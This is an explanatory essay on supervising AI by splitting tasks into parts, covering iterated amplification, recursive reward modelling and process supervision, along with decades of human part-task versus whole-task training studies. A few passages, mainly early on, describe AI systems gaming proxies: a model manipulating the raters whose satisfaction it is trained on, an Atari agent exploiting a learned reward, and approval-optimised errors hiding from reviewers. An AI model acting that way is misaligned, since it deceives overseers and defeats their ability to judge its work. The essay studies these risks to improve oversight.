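# When supervising the parts of a task does not produce competence at the whole

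## What is oversight by decomposition, and what would it mean for it to fail?

Oversight by decomposition is a way of supervising an AI system on work that is too large or difficult for a person to judge in one piece. The supervisor splits the work into pieces, handles each one, and combines the results into an answer, or a verdict, on the whole. This method is one branch of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that a person cannot reliably judge unaided. The whole task is the task whose result somebody wants, done from start to finish. A subtask is a piece of it that someone can practise, perform or judge separately. Decomposition is splitting a whole task into subtasks, and recomposition is combining their results into a result for the whole.

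Oversight by decomposition assumes that if each subtask is done well, the whole task will be too. This is often true, and most large organisations depend on it. When it is not true, the failure may go unnoticed, since the supervisor is checking subtasks because they could not check the whole.

### When the whole is too hard to judge

Training a machine-learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted these signals by source. A program can compute some, such as who won a game of Go, and people can provide others, such as the label for a photograph or a judgment of whether a car drove well. They argued that neither source works for setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. Such tasks are "beyond human scale" because a single person can neither do them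 nor take in enough of the situation to judge another's attempt. Waiting to see how the transit system performs would give an accurate signal, but only after about ten years. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, added cases where the result is extremely technical, such as machine code, or where its effects appear slowly, such as those of a new gene in an ecosystem.

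Evaluators are tempted to judge something easier that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction. A system trained hard enough on these ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them. Leike and colleagues reproduce a small case of the problem in Atari games, where they trained an agent against a fixed, learned estimate of its score. The estimated score kept rising while the real score plummeted.

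A task can be hard to specify but easy to judge. Few people could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These are the tasks that call for scalable oversight.

Ordinary people judging ordinary test questions can already be less accurate than the model they would oversee. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on the same questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The raters were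 laypeople recruited online, and experts might have done far better.

That gap between laypeople and experts also makes it possible to study the subject by experiment. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses tasks that specialists can do but unaided laypeople and current AI systems cannot. Laypeople try to get good answers from the system, and the results are checked against what specialists know. In a first trial, people who simply chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant did alone and better than they did unaided.

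### Iterated amplification, step by step

The scheme that Christiano and colleagues proposed is iterated amplification. It involves a person, H, and a model in training, X. H does not have to answer a hard question alone, because H can call on copies of X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of H and the copies. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it, giving A₁. H asks another, up to a fixed number k, then writes an answer A to the original question. The transcript of the exchange is (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
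2. People are slow and expensive, so a second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to imitate H's decisions: which subquestions to ask, and how to combine the subanswers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs (Q, A). The pairs leave out the subquestions, so X learns to give the combined answer directly.

The last step, which later writers call distillation, trains a single model to do the work of a team. Copies of that model then form a stronger team.

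One puzzle in the paper shows how X learns to answer progressively harder questions. Let σ be a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. The task is to find where item x ends up after several shuffles. H knows that six shuffles are three shuffles done twice, so σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x)). H asks X where x goes after three shuffles, hears y, asks where y goes after three, hears z, and answers z. X then trains only on the result, that six shuffles take x to z. Once X is reliable at six, H can handle twelve the same way, or thirteen with one extra shuffle at the end. At first, X answers at random, and H can settle only the questions that need no help. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can use X's help to settle slightly harder questions. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have answered.

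Christiano and colleagues tried this on five such puzzles. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. This took only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H per puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. But H in these experiments was a short hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

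The main requirement for oversight by decomposition to work on such tasks is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. X still has something to learn from even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, and the copies may work one after another where the task does not allow parallel work. The training questions must also include both the questions people care about and every subquestion that H might ask along the way. This requirement concerns coverage, or how well the situations met in training include those met while doing the whole task.

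Mistakes in subanswers can also cause mistakes in the answers built from them. In the shuffling example, H needs two correct subanswers. If X is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, both will be correct only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below.

The trained model need not work the way the team did. They write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and the model may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as a strength because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it all at once.

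### Splitting the judging, and splitting the steps

Leike and colleagues applied the same idea to evaluating results. In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on what an agent does, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to score well on those predictions. In recursive reward modelling, an agent trained on unaided feedback helps the person evaluate the next, more capable agent, which then helps with the one after. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the person combines these reports into one evaluation. Leike and colleagues regard the scheme as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. They say the split must be "exhaustive", because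 the agent may change any unassessed aspect arbitrarily. They also worry that the helpers' small mistakes could grow into larger ones in later rounds, and leave open whether this happens.

One can also divide a task into steps. A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning step by step. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step, which shows where a solution went wrong and catches errors even when the final answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) set out this contrast for language models.

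Feedback on steps takes a lot of work because, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out, an expert has to evaluate every step of every attempt, or a formal verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct) has to check each inference. It also requires steps that can be judged right or wrong on their own. The evidence for process supervision comes mainly from mathematics and programming, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), and open-ended work often has no labels for whether each step is right.

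### One dinner, three failures

Suppose eight guests are coming to dinner, and the menu is roast chicken, a cream sauce, vegetables and an apple tart. Each dish is a subtask. The whole task is to serve hot food that arrives together and that the guests can eat.

In a failure of transfer, a learner trained on subtasks cannot do the whole task. For example, an instructor teaches a novice cook four dishes on four separate evenings, and the novice learns to make each of them well. The novice then has to cook all four alone for one dinner. The tart needs the oven at a heat that would ruin the chicken, and the sauce splits while the novice is draining the vegetables. None of the lessons involved deciding when each dish goes into the oven, or leaving a sauce alone for a minute.

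Now suppose four good cooks replace the novice, each in a separate kitchen. Nobody has to learn anything. Each dish is excellent on its own, but the chicken has gone cold waiting for the sauce, and the sauce is far too salty for the chicken because the two cooks each assumed the other would use less salt. This is a failure of assembly, in which separate workers' results do not fit together.

Finally, oversight by decomposition can fail in judgement, when a judge approves every subtask but misjudges the whole. For example, a host must decide whether to serve a dinner, whoever cooked it, but has no time to taste everything. A helper tastes and approves each of the four dishes, so the host concludes that the dinner is fine. However, one guest cannot eat dairy, and every dish contains butter or cream. The helper was right that each dish tasted good, and nobody asked whether every guest could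 eat it. Or the questions may have been the right ones, but the helper had a cold that dulled every tasting, so four approvals carried little more information than one.

A failure of assembly makes the dinner bad, while a failure of judgement leaves the host mistaken about how good it is. The two are worst together, because a host who can only add up verdicts on individual dishes will serve a badly assembled dinner that a host able to judge the whole meal would have noticed and replaced.

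Xu and colleagues found a case where decomposition left out the necessary question. In one condition of their study, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average and proposed answers. People supplied answers where the model was unsure, roughly a fifth of the time, and the model combined the results into a final answer. This helped when a question broke into independent pieces, and accuracy on questions about long texts rose by 25 percentage points. Accuracy did not rise on three sets of questions about deception. There, the model created subtasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The comparison covered only 122 test questions across eight datasets, so the size of each gain is rough, but the reason for the failure is clear from the subtasks.

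*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure on 3,957 safety-related items, using Google's Gemini to split them into subtasks. With this help, the accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the items Gemini got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. The pattern is still awkward for oversight, because the human verdicts improved on average but shared more of the model errors that the humans were there to catch.

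### Which scheme risks which failure

Iterated amplification is less exposed to a failure of transfer than it might seem, because X trains on whole questions and assembled answers. In the dinner example, X practises making entire dinners by copying a team's, rather than practising only the sauce before cooking for eight guests. X still depends on transfer to some extent, since it will face questions in use that it never saw in training, but generalizing from subtasks to whole tasks is not the main transfer it has to make.

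Instead, success depends mainly on recomposition. Christiano and colleagues assume no outside measure of a good answer, so X learns whatever standard H applies when combining the subanswers. If H weighs the cost of a transit system against its usefulness badly, X learns to do the same. After distillation, X no longer produces the subanswers that might have revealed the fault. When the question asks for an evaluation, such as "which of these two designs is better?", bad recomposition is also a failure of judgement.

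Recursive reward modelling is exposed mainly to failures of judgement. The novel-writing agent practises the whole task, because it writes whole novels throughout training, but the combined evaluation of those novels can be wrong. This is a worse problem than it would be for a host judging one dinner, because training changes the agent in response to the verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising for human approval concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Process supervision is in a similar position when the model writes complete solutions and the supervisor marks the steps. The model practises the whole task, but it is an open question whether a run of approved steps amounts to a good solution.

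The risk of a failure of transfer is greatest when a developer trains a model only on subtasks and then gives it the whole task. Developers may be tempted to do this when they can get reliable feedback only on subtasks. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar approach, training a model on easier tasks and trusting the skill to carry over to harder ones. They point out that nobody can measure whether the skill carried over without a way to evaluate the harder task. A failure of assembly is a constant risk in any system that still divides the task when deployed and gives the subtasks to separate agents.

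Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing schemes have a satisfactory way of recombining uncertain results. Their example is ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is safe. Together the papers are reassuring if they are treated as independent, but they are much weaker evidence if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how such systems behave. This can happen even if the reviewers of each paper made no error beyond accepting that assumption, as everyone else did. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, named the more hopeful view the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, and they too treat its truth as something to measure.

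### What experiments on people can add

Psychologists have studied learning by parts for much longer than computer scientists have. In *A Review of the Literature on Part-Task and Whole-Task Training*, Teague, Gittelman and Park (1994) trace the experiments to 1900, when Steffens had people memorise poetry either by the stanza or a few lines at a time. In part-task training, the learner practises subtasks separately before performing the whole task, whereas in whole-task training the learner practises the whole task from the start and so never has to recombine the subtasks.

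Such experiments should measure transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance on another. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes near transfer, to tasks that resemble the training, from far transfer, to tasks that differ enough in difficulty or structure that learners must adapt what they know. One piece of learning or activity can also harm another, which is called interference, and when earlier training lowers later performance, psychologists call it negative transfer. For example, the novice who learned the sauce on a quiet Tuesday evening may have learned to stand over it and stir constantly, a habit that made a good sauce then but lets the vegetables boil dry on Saturday.

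These experiments bear most directly on failures of transfer, because the same learner trains on subtasks and is then tested on the whole. They cannot show whether four cooks' dishes will go together, or whether a host should trust four separate approvals. They may still offer a hint about both, since the dependence of one dish on another causes difficulty for the novice and the cooks alike, and can mislead the host.

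Human trainees have an advantage over models overseen by decomposition. Part-task training, as Plott and colleagues define it, ends with practice of the whole task, and a flight instructor or piano teacher can tell whether that practice went well. A supervisor who turned to subtasks because nobody could judge the whole task cannot provide this final stage of supervised practice.

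## When do people learn better by parts, and when as a whole?

In the poetry experiments of 1900, the whole task was to recite a text from memory without a mistake, which anyone can judge. Steffens (1900), in *Experimentelle Beiträge zur Lehre vom ökonomischen Lernen*, found that people finished sooner when they learned a passage as a whole than in pieces, even though each piece was easier than the whole.

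Three years later Pentschew repeated the comparison with more kinds of material and more measures, in a study that Lipmann summarised in a survey of new publications. Adults and children learned rows of 8 to 24 nonsense syllables, read off a rotating drum, and passages of poetry one to four stanzas long. Pentschew recorded how many readings they needed and how long they took, and had them relearn the material later. With one small exception, adults needed fewer readings when they learned a row of syllables as a whole, and they generally needed more readings the more pieces the row was divided into. Children showed the opposite pattern with syllables. With poetry, both adults and children needed fewer readings when they learned the whole, and this advantage grew with the length of the material.

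Learning poetry as a whole often took longer, even when it took fewer readings, which Pentschew attributed to fatigue slowing the learners. Which method did better could therefore depend on whether the experimenter counted readings or minutes. It could also depend on how the trials were spaced. In *The relative efficiency of the whole, part and progressive part methods*, Stroud and Ridgeway (1932) had people learn poetry under massed practice, with the trials close together. The whole method was less efficient than either of the part methods, though the three hardly differed when people relearned the poems.

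Pentschew's explanation for the advantage of whole learning has held up better than the finding that the advantage exists. Someone who learns the whole forms only the associations that the whole requires. Someone who repeats the first stanza ten times also practises going from its last line back to its first, which reciting the poem never requires, and may then forget part of that stanza while working on the second. In one version of the experiment, learners read the entire row every time but concentrated on one group of syllables. People who could direct their attention easily did even better this way than with ordinary whole learning. This suggests that concentrating on a part did them no harm as long as they read it within the whole row.

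Learning a part first can even be worse than learning something irrelevant. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. Endel Tulving reported in 1966 that people who had already learned half of a list did worse at learning the full list than people who had first learned unrelated words. Elmes, Roediger and colleagues, in *Positive and negative part/whole transfer in free recall*, found no such negative transfer after six or eight trials on the half list, when learners had not yet settled on their own groupings of the words. After sixteen trials, it appeared only when learners saw both lists one word at a time. Grouping had increased in every condition by then, so it cannot alone explain the harm.

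When McGeoch reviewed the research in 1931, the evidence slightly favoured the whole method, but it was weak. Teague and colleagues note that the differences were small and that some of the early studies had a single subject, who was sometimes the experimenter. McGeoch concluded that "there is no inherently superior method", because the result depended on factors including the learner, the material and the delay before the learner had to use the skill. This was probably correct, but it gave instructors little help in choosing a method.

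### Complexity and organisation

Teague and colleagues credit Crafts (1932) with a more useful question, which features of a task favour one method over the other. Naylor (1962), in *Parameters affecting relative efficiency of part and whole training methods*, answered it for the US Navy's training-device centre from the literature of the previous three decades. The answer uses two dimensions. Task complexity is how demanding each subtask is when taken alone. Task organisation is how strongly the subtasks depend on one another in the whole task. A task can be high on one and low on the other:

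| | Low organisation | High organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | Laying a table for eight. Putting out plates, folding napkins and filling glasses are all easy, and none affects the others. | Skipping with a rope. Turning the rope and jumping are both easy, but each has to match the timing of the other. |
| **High complexity** | Giving a recital of three difficult piano pieces. Each takes months to learn, but learning one hardly changes how to play the next. | Landing on an aircraft carrier. Speed, descent and alignment are each hard to control, and correcting one disturbs the others. |

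Under Naylor's rule, now usually known as the Naylor-Briggs hypothesis, whole-task training is better for highly organised tasks at every level of complexity. For tasks with little organisation, part-task training becomes the better choice as complexity rises. Under this rule, a child learning to skip should start by skipping, without separate lessons in rope-turning and jumping, and a trainee pilot should practise entire landings. A pianist learning three pieces should practise them one at a time, while the method hardly matters for laying the table.

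The rule makes sense as a balance between the benefit of practising subtasks separately and the difficulty of combining them later. Separate practice lets the learner give a subtask full attention, which helps more when the subtask is hard. But combining the subtasks is harder when they depend on one another. For three of the four tasks in the table, weighing these two effects gives a fairly clear answer. Landing on a carrier is the difficult case, because its subtasks are both hard and dependent on one another. The rule assumes that in such cases the difficulty of combining the subtasks always outweighs the benefit of practising them separately. The argument doesn't guarantee this, and some of the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the rule comes from tasks of this kind.

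### The experiments behind the rule

Briggs and Naylor (1962) compared four training methods on a tracking task, in which a person works a control to keep a drifting marker on target. Their version had three dimensions, so there were three drifts to correct at once. Male undergraduates trained in one of these ways before they moved to the final task:

- **Whole:** practising all three dimensions together from the start.
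- **Pure-part:** practising each dimension alone.
- **Progressive-part:** adding new dimensions to those already practised, so that the learner combined some of them before reaching the whole task.
- **Simplified-whole:** practising all three dimensions together, with controls that were easier to manage.

Whole and progressive-part practice worked about equally well, and both worked better than pure-part or simplified-whole practice. Practice on the simplified task helped, but transfer was less than 100%, meaning that it helped less than the same amount of practice on the final task. The progressive-part result matters because those learners also spent time on subtasks, but began combining them sooner than the pure-part learners did.

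One tracking task could not show whether the best training method depended on a task's complexity and organisation. Briggs, Naylor and Fuchs (1962) took up that question in *Whole versus part training as function of task dimensions*, a companion report to Naylor's review. Naylor and Briggs (1963) then tested it with a Markov prediction task. In a Markov process, the probability of each possible next event depends only on the present event. Someone who watches the sequence long enough can learn to predict it as far as it is predictable.

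This kind of task suits the purpose because the experimenter can set both dimensions numerically. Imagine a screen that shows one coloured letter after another, where the learner has to predict the next letter and the next colour. Predicting letters is one subtask and predicting colours is the other. Complexity depends on how regular each sequence is: if B follows A nine times out of ten, the letters are easy to learn, and if B follows A six times out of ten, they are harder. The task has no organisation when letters depend only on letters and colours only on colours. In symbols, with L and C for the present letter and colour and L′ and C′ for the next ones:

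P(L′, C′ | L, C) = P(L′ | L) × P(C′ | C)

When two subtasks are independent, a learner who has mastered both knows everything needed for the whole task. But suppose the task is to predict the next letter in a sequence of coloured letters, where B always follows a red A, C always follows a blue A, and the colours are random. Someone who practises with the colours hidden will see B follow A half of the time and C the other half. However much they practise, they won't be able to predict the letter after an A with more than 50% accuracy, although someone who sees the colours could get it right every time. The pattern that makes the whole task easy is missing from both subtasks. Real tasks are seldom this extreme, but this is the clearest way in which practice on subtasks can fail to teach the whole.

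Naylor and Briggs trained eight groups, one for each combination of high or low complexity, high or low organisation, and part or whole training. They found that the better training method depended on the kind of task. According to the summary in *Supporting Mathematical Argumentation and Proof Skills* (Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer, 2021), part training suited hard subtasks that depended little on each other, and whole training suited easy subtasks that depended heavily on each other. Naylor and Briggs drew the same rule from this result that Naylor had drawn from the earlier literature.

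The organisation of a task can also affect how much skill people retain. In *Effects Of Task Organization, Training Time, And Retention Interval*, Naylor, Briggs and Reed (1962) had people practise a task for two or three weeks, then tested them again one or four weeks later. The task combined three-dimensional tracking with a procedure of fixed responses to signals. Skill loss depended on how organised the task was only among people who had trained for two weeks. A comparison of training methods might therefore come out differently after one week of practice than after five.

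### How well the rule has held up

The evidence for the rule was a review of older studies and a few laboratory experiments. Stammers (1980) objected that few studies had tested the rule and that some of those had contradicted it. According to Teague and colleagues, Stammers blamed the inconsistency on the rule's two dimensions, task complexity and task organisation, because researchers had no agreed way to measure whether either was high or low and found it hard even to say what the terms meant.

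In a Markov task the experimenter sets the dependence between subtasks in advance, but nobody has an equivalent number for playing the piano or landing an aircraft. If part training works better on a task like these, a defender of the rule can reply that the task must have been less organised than it looked. To test the rule, or use it to choose a training method, someone has to measure organisation before training begins.

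Stammers also had 72 undergraduates track a dot on a screen. Whole practice gained an advantage as complexity increased, which the rule predicts for an organised task. But this happened only in comparison with learners who had switched late from the subtasks to the whole task, and the advantage disappeared with further practice. This suggests that the rule may sometimes describe how long learners take to adjust to the whole task more than how well they can eventually do it.

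Other results contradict the rule. Teague and colleagues list a 1968 experiment by Anderson in which first-grade children learned to solve concept problems. The task was difficult and highly organised, yet the children remembered more after part training. Teague and colleagues also count Goggin and Stokes (1969) as contrary evidence. In that experiment, people learned strings of words that resembled English to different degrees. The closer a string is to English, the more each word depends on its neighbours, so this varies organisation fairly directly. In Ash (1988), 61 people without musical experience learned to play a keyboard, and part training worked better.

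Carrier landings, the difficult case in the table, also showed the opposite of the expected result. Wightman and Sistrunk (1987) trained 40 male students on a simulator. Students who practised the final actions of the landing first, then added earlier stretches of the approach one at a time, did better on the complete landing than students who had practised the whole landing from the start.

Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. Teague and colleagues cite a 1989 computer-game study by Mané, Adams and Donchin as a case of part training doing well on a difficult, organised task. But their table of results lists the comparison as adaptive training, in which the difficulty changes with the learner's performance, rather than ordinary whole practice. *The Training of Complex Task Performance*, by Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues (1989), also mentions earlier gains from part training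 on the game Space Fortress. Without a common measure of organisation, it is also hard to say how many of these tasks were as organised as a carrier landing.

The evidence seems to have shifted towards part training in the 1960s. *Instructional Control and Part/Whole-Task Training* (Mattoon, 1994) observes that most studies from 1900 to the early 1960s favoured whole training, while later studies with simulators were more favourable to part training. Teague and colleagues suggest that whole training did well in the early studies because learners could take in a short piece of text all at once. This explains why Pentschew's children learned nonsense syllables better in groups, since the syllables were hard to hold together, but not why the advantage of whole learning grew as the poems became longer. By the 1960s researchers had changed several things at once, including the tasks, the equipment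 and the ways of dividing the work, so the trend does not show which of these mattered.

In Mattoon's own experiment, the effects of part and whole training also depended on whether the computer or the trainee controlled extra instruction, a factor the rule leaves out. Trainee officers learned to estimate the position and heading of aircraft from two simulated cockpit displays, either as four subtasks or in a single lesson. In one version of the lesson, the computer gave extra instruction to trainees whose practice scores were too low. In another, trainees decided for themselves whether they needed more help. In the computer-controlled version, trainees who learned by parts made faster estimates and spent less time on instruction. This may be because the computer could identify which subtask a trainee had not yet mastered, but the experiment does not establish that.

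### Where to make the cuts

Newell, Carlton, Fisher and Rutter (1989) offered an explanation for the contrary results. They found part training better than whole training for 96 young men learning a computer game, and argued that it works when the subtasks are "natural" subunits, each made up of coordinated activity that belongs together in the whole task. Holding had made a similar call in 1965 for parts that are "small wholes". Newell and colleagues added that the benefits last only if the learner also understands the goal and overall strategy of the whole task.

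On this view, the amount of organisation a learner has to cope with depends partly on how the instructor divides the task. Separating the rope-turning from the jumping removes the timing, which is the only difficult part of skipping, but practising one slow skip at a time preserves it. Wightman and Sistrunk's trainees may have succeeded for the same reason. Because the instructors divided the approach into stretches of time, a trainee on the final stretch could still practise controlling speed, descent and alignment together. Separate lessons on speed and descent would have removed the need to coordinate them.

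A task with independent subtasks is easier to divide for practice. Nettelbeck and Kirby (1976) taught 30 women with mild intellectual disabilities to thread an industrial sewing machine. The women learned faster and performed better when they practised the procedure in parts. Nettelbeck and Kirby noted that the task separated easily into independent subtasks with a common goal. Under the rule, part training would be the better choice here too, as long as the subtasks were demanding for these learners. Complexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, because a subtask that is trivial for one person may take up all of another's attention.

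The idea of natural subunits preserves much of the rule, but it has the same weakness that Stammers found in the original. An instructor needs to recognise a natural subunit before training on it. If the only evidence that a cut was natural is that part training worked, the instructor finds out too late to use it. Where instructors can see what passes between subtasks, as in the Markov example, they can check whether a cut removes something the learner will need. That is much harder when the subtasks are steps of reasoning.

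### A modern test on mathematical proofs

Sommerhoff and colleagues studied this question for reasoning, using a course on writing mathematical proofs. They identified four resources that a student draws on: knowledge of the topic, knowledge of what counts as a valid proof, the ability to recognise which methods suit a problem, and general problem-solving skill. A student may need all four in the same line of a proof, so they are not subtasks in the usual sense. Proof writing therefore combines demanding components that depend strongly on one another, as a carrier landing does.

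The 45 participants were mathematics students at a German university, most in their first year. They chose between two groups without knowing that the teaching would differ. In the sequential group, each of four two-hour sessions concentrated on one resource. In the concurrent group, every session covered all four, and students analysed each problem with two of them in mind. Both groups had the same eight proof problems and the same amount of teaching, and they swapped instructors halfway through. Following Naylor and Briggs, Sommerhoff and colleagues expected the sequential group to learn the separate resources better. They expected the concurrent group to do at least as well on complete proofs, partly because a meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues had found part training less useful for subtasks that people must do at the same time.

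The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| | Sequential, before | Sequential, after | Concurrent, before | Concurrent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic knowledge | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Knowledge of valid proof | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Recognising useful methods | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Problem solving | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| **Writing complete proofs** | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

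The two courses did not differ significantly in their effect on complete proofs. On the separate resources, the only significant difference was that the concurrent group did better at recognising useful methods, contrary to what Sommerhoff and colleagues had expected. Neither half of their prediction received much support, but the sample was large enough to detect only large differences. The study was also a weak test of the rule, because students in both groups wrote complete proofs during the course.

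Sommerhoff and colleagues also divided the students by their first proof score. Among the weaker students, the 8 in the concurrent group improved from 0.15 to 0.23, while the 11 in the sequential group stayed at 0.22. The stronger students got worse in both groups. Sommerhoff and colleagues suggest that the new approach may have suited beginners and disrupted students who already had their own methods. One weaker student, for example, crossed out a correct first line, apparently to follow the procedure from the course. But the groups are very small, and students with unusually low or high scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, regardless of the teaching in between.

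In each group, students improved on most of the four resources, and by a lot on some, but their scores on complete proofs fell slightly. The second set of proofs may have been harder, or the students may have needed more than three days to put the resources to use. An instructor who tested only the resources would not have known there was a decline to explain.

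## Does it matter whether subtasks are done in sequence or at the same time?

To apply the Naylor-Briggs hypothesis, an instructor has to know how strongly the subtasks depend on one another, which is hard to measure in advance. It is much easier to see whether they overlap in time. For example, a cook rolls out pastry before baking it, but stirs a sauce while watching the vegetables. If part training works for subtasks done in sequence and fails for subtasks done at the same time, instructors have a rule they can apply before training starts. The evidence partly supports this rule. Separate practice does seem to put learners at a disadvantage when subtasks overlap, but it doesn't reliably help when they follow one another.

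### Three ways to divide a task

In 1985, Wightman and Lintern reviewed research on tracking and vehicle control and distinguished three ways of dividing a task. Segmentation divides a task by time or distance, so that the learner practises one stretch of it. Fractionation separates subtasks that people perform at the same time. Simplification keeps all the subtasks together but makes them easier. For a learner driver, practising only the last part of a parking manoeuvre is segmentation, steering while the instructor works the pedals is fractionation, and driving round an empty car park is simplification.

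This distinction limits what some of the older evidence shows. The pure-part training in Briggs and Naylor's tracking experiment, for example, was fractionation. According to Wightman's *Part-Task Training Strategies in Simulated Carrier Landing Final Approach Training* (1983), most experiments on tasks of this kind had used fractionation, including those in which part training did worse than whole training on complex, highly organised tasks. Those experiments are evidence against fractionating such tasks, but they don't show what happens when the instructor divides the same task into stretches of time.

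### Learning to land from the deck backwards

Wightman's report describes in full the carrier-landing experiment that Wightman and Sistrunk published in 1987. A pilot approaching the ship has to control height with the throttle, control the angle of the wings to the airflow by moving the stick forward and back, and line up with the deck by moving the stick left and right, all at the same time. A light on the deck shows whether the aircraft is above or below the correct path. Three-quarters of a mile out, the aircraft has to be about 12 feet off the path before the light moves, but close to the ship one foot is enough.

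All the students first tried two complete landings in the simulator and then flew 48 practice approaches. Half of them started every approach 6,000 feet from the ship. The other half flew 16 approaches from 2,000 feet, then 16 from 4,000, then 16 from 6,000. Starting with the last segment and adding the earlier ones is called backward chaining. The students who practiced this way flew two-thirds as far as the others, 192,000 feet compared with 288,000.

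The next day everyone flew complete landings without coaching. Over the first 14 landings, the typical error in height was 0.55 degrees for the backward-chaining students and 0.70 degrees for those who had practised the whole approach. The training method mattered most for students who had scored poorly on Wightman's video-game test of motor skill. Among students who had practised the whole approach, only the high scorers caught up with the backward-chaining students during the test in the last 1,000 feet of the approach.

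Wightman proposed two explanations. One is that a student who starts near the ship begins exactly on the correct path, so any error is new and its cause is obvious, while a student who flies the whole approach is still correcting mistakes made farther from the ship. The other is that touchdown is the most rewarding moment of the task, and backward chaining lets students experience a good one earlier in training. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the hardest part of a carrier landing is also the last.

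Among Wightman's backward-chaining students whose aircraft handled the same way throughout, average error rose each time the starting point moved back. Wightman measured error over the last 1,000 feet, which every approach included. It had fallen to 0.74 degrees by the end of the approaches from 2,000 feet, but rose to 1.21 when the students began starting from 4,000 feet. It partly recovered, then rose to 1.54 when they began starting from 6,000, and was 0.87 by the end of practice. The last 1,000 feet hadn't changed, but the students now reached them with whatever errors they had made on the way, and they had 32 approaches to get used to that. These averages come from only about ten people, so the exact sizes of the jumps are uncertain.

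The experiment also tested simplification by having half of the students in each group start with a lightly loaded aircraft that responded quickly to the throttle, then fly heavier, more sluggish ones as practice went on. This did not improve height control overall. Among students with low video-game scores, it raised the error on the test from 0.61 to 0.82 degrees.

So segmentation can work well and simplification badly for the same kind of task. Wightman cautioned that the participants were college students, not trainee pilots, and were tested in the simulator they had trained in. The final third of the backward-chaining programme was ordinary whole-task practice, so the result does not show that practising the segments alone would have been enough.

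### Twenty-two studies together

Plott and colleagues summarise a 2013 meta-analysis in which Wickens and colleagues combined 22 studies of part training. The studies supplied 65 comparisons between part and whole training, each with a test on the whole task. The tasks included Morse code, poetry, legal presentations and simulated driving, according to *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment* (McDermott, Carolan and colleagues, 2013). The analysis excluded studies of schoolchildren and the elderly because the US Army wanted results that would apply to its trainees.

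Wickens and colleagues used two measures of how well part training worked. One, the transfer ratio, is the average final test score after part training divided by the average after whole-task training. If those averages are 40 and 50 points, the ratio is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80, meaning that scores were 20% lower after part training. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

The second measure, Hedges' g, compares the gap between the groups with the spread of individual scores. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 points, g is about (40 − 50) ÷ 10 = −1.0, and few part-trained people will beat the average whole-trained person. If the standard deviation is 40 points, g is about −0.25, and a great many will. The transfer ratio is 0.80 in both cases. (The full formula for g also includes a small correction for sample size.)

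| | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Subtasks done in sequence | no cost or benefit | no cost or benefit |
| Subtasks done at the same time | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Harder tasks | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| Easier tasks | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Novices | 0.84 | −0.25 |
| Experienced learners | 0.84 | −0.93 |

The two measures always agree in direction, but they sometimes differ greatly in size. Overall, the ratio suggests that part training lowered scores by 13%, while g is close to zero. One reason is that Wickens and colleagues could calculate a ratio for all 65 comparisons but g for only 35. The result for subtasks done at the same time is firmer because both measures show substantially worse performance after part training. Scores were 29% lower, and if they follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means the average part-trained learner would beat only about 36% of whole-trained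 learners.

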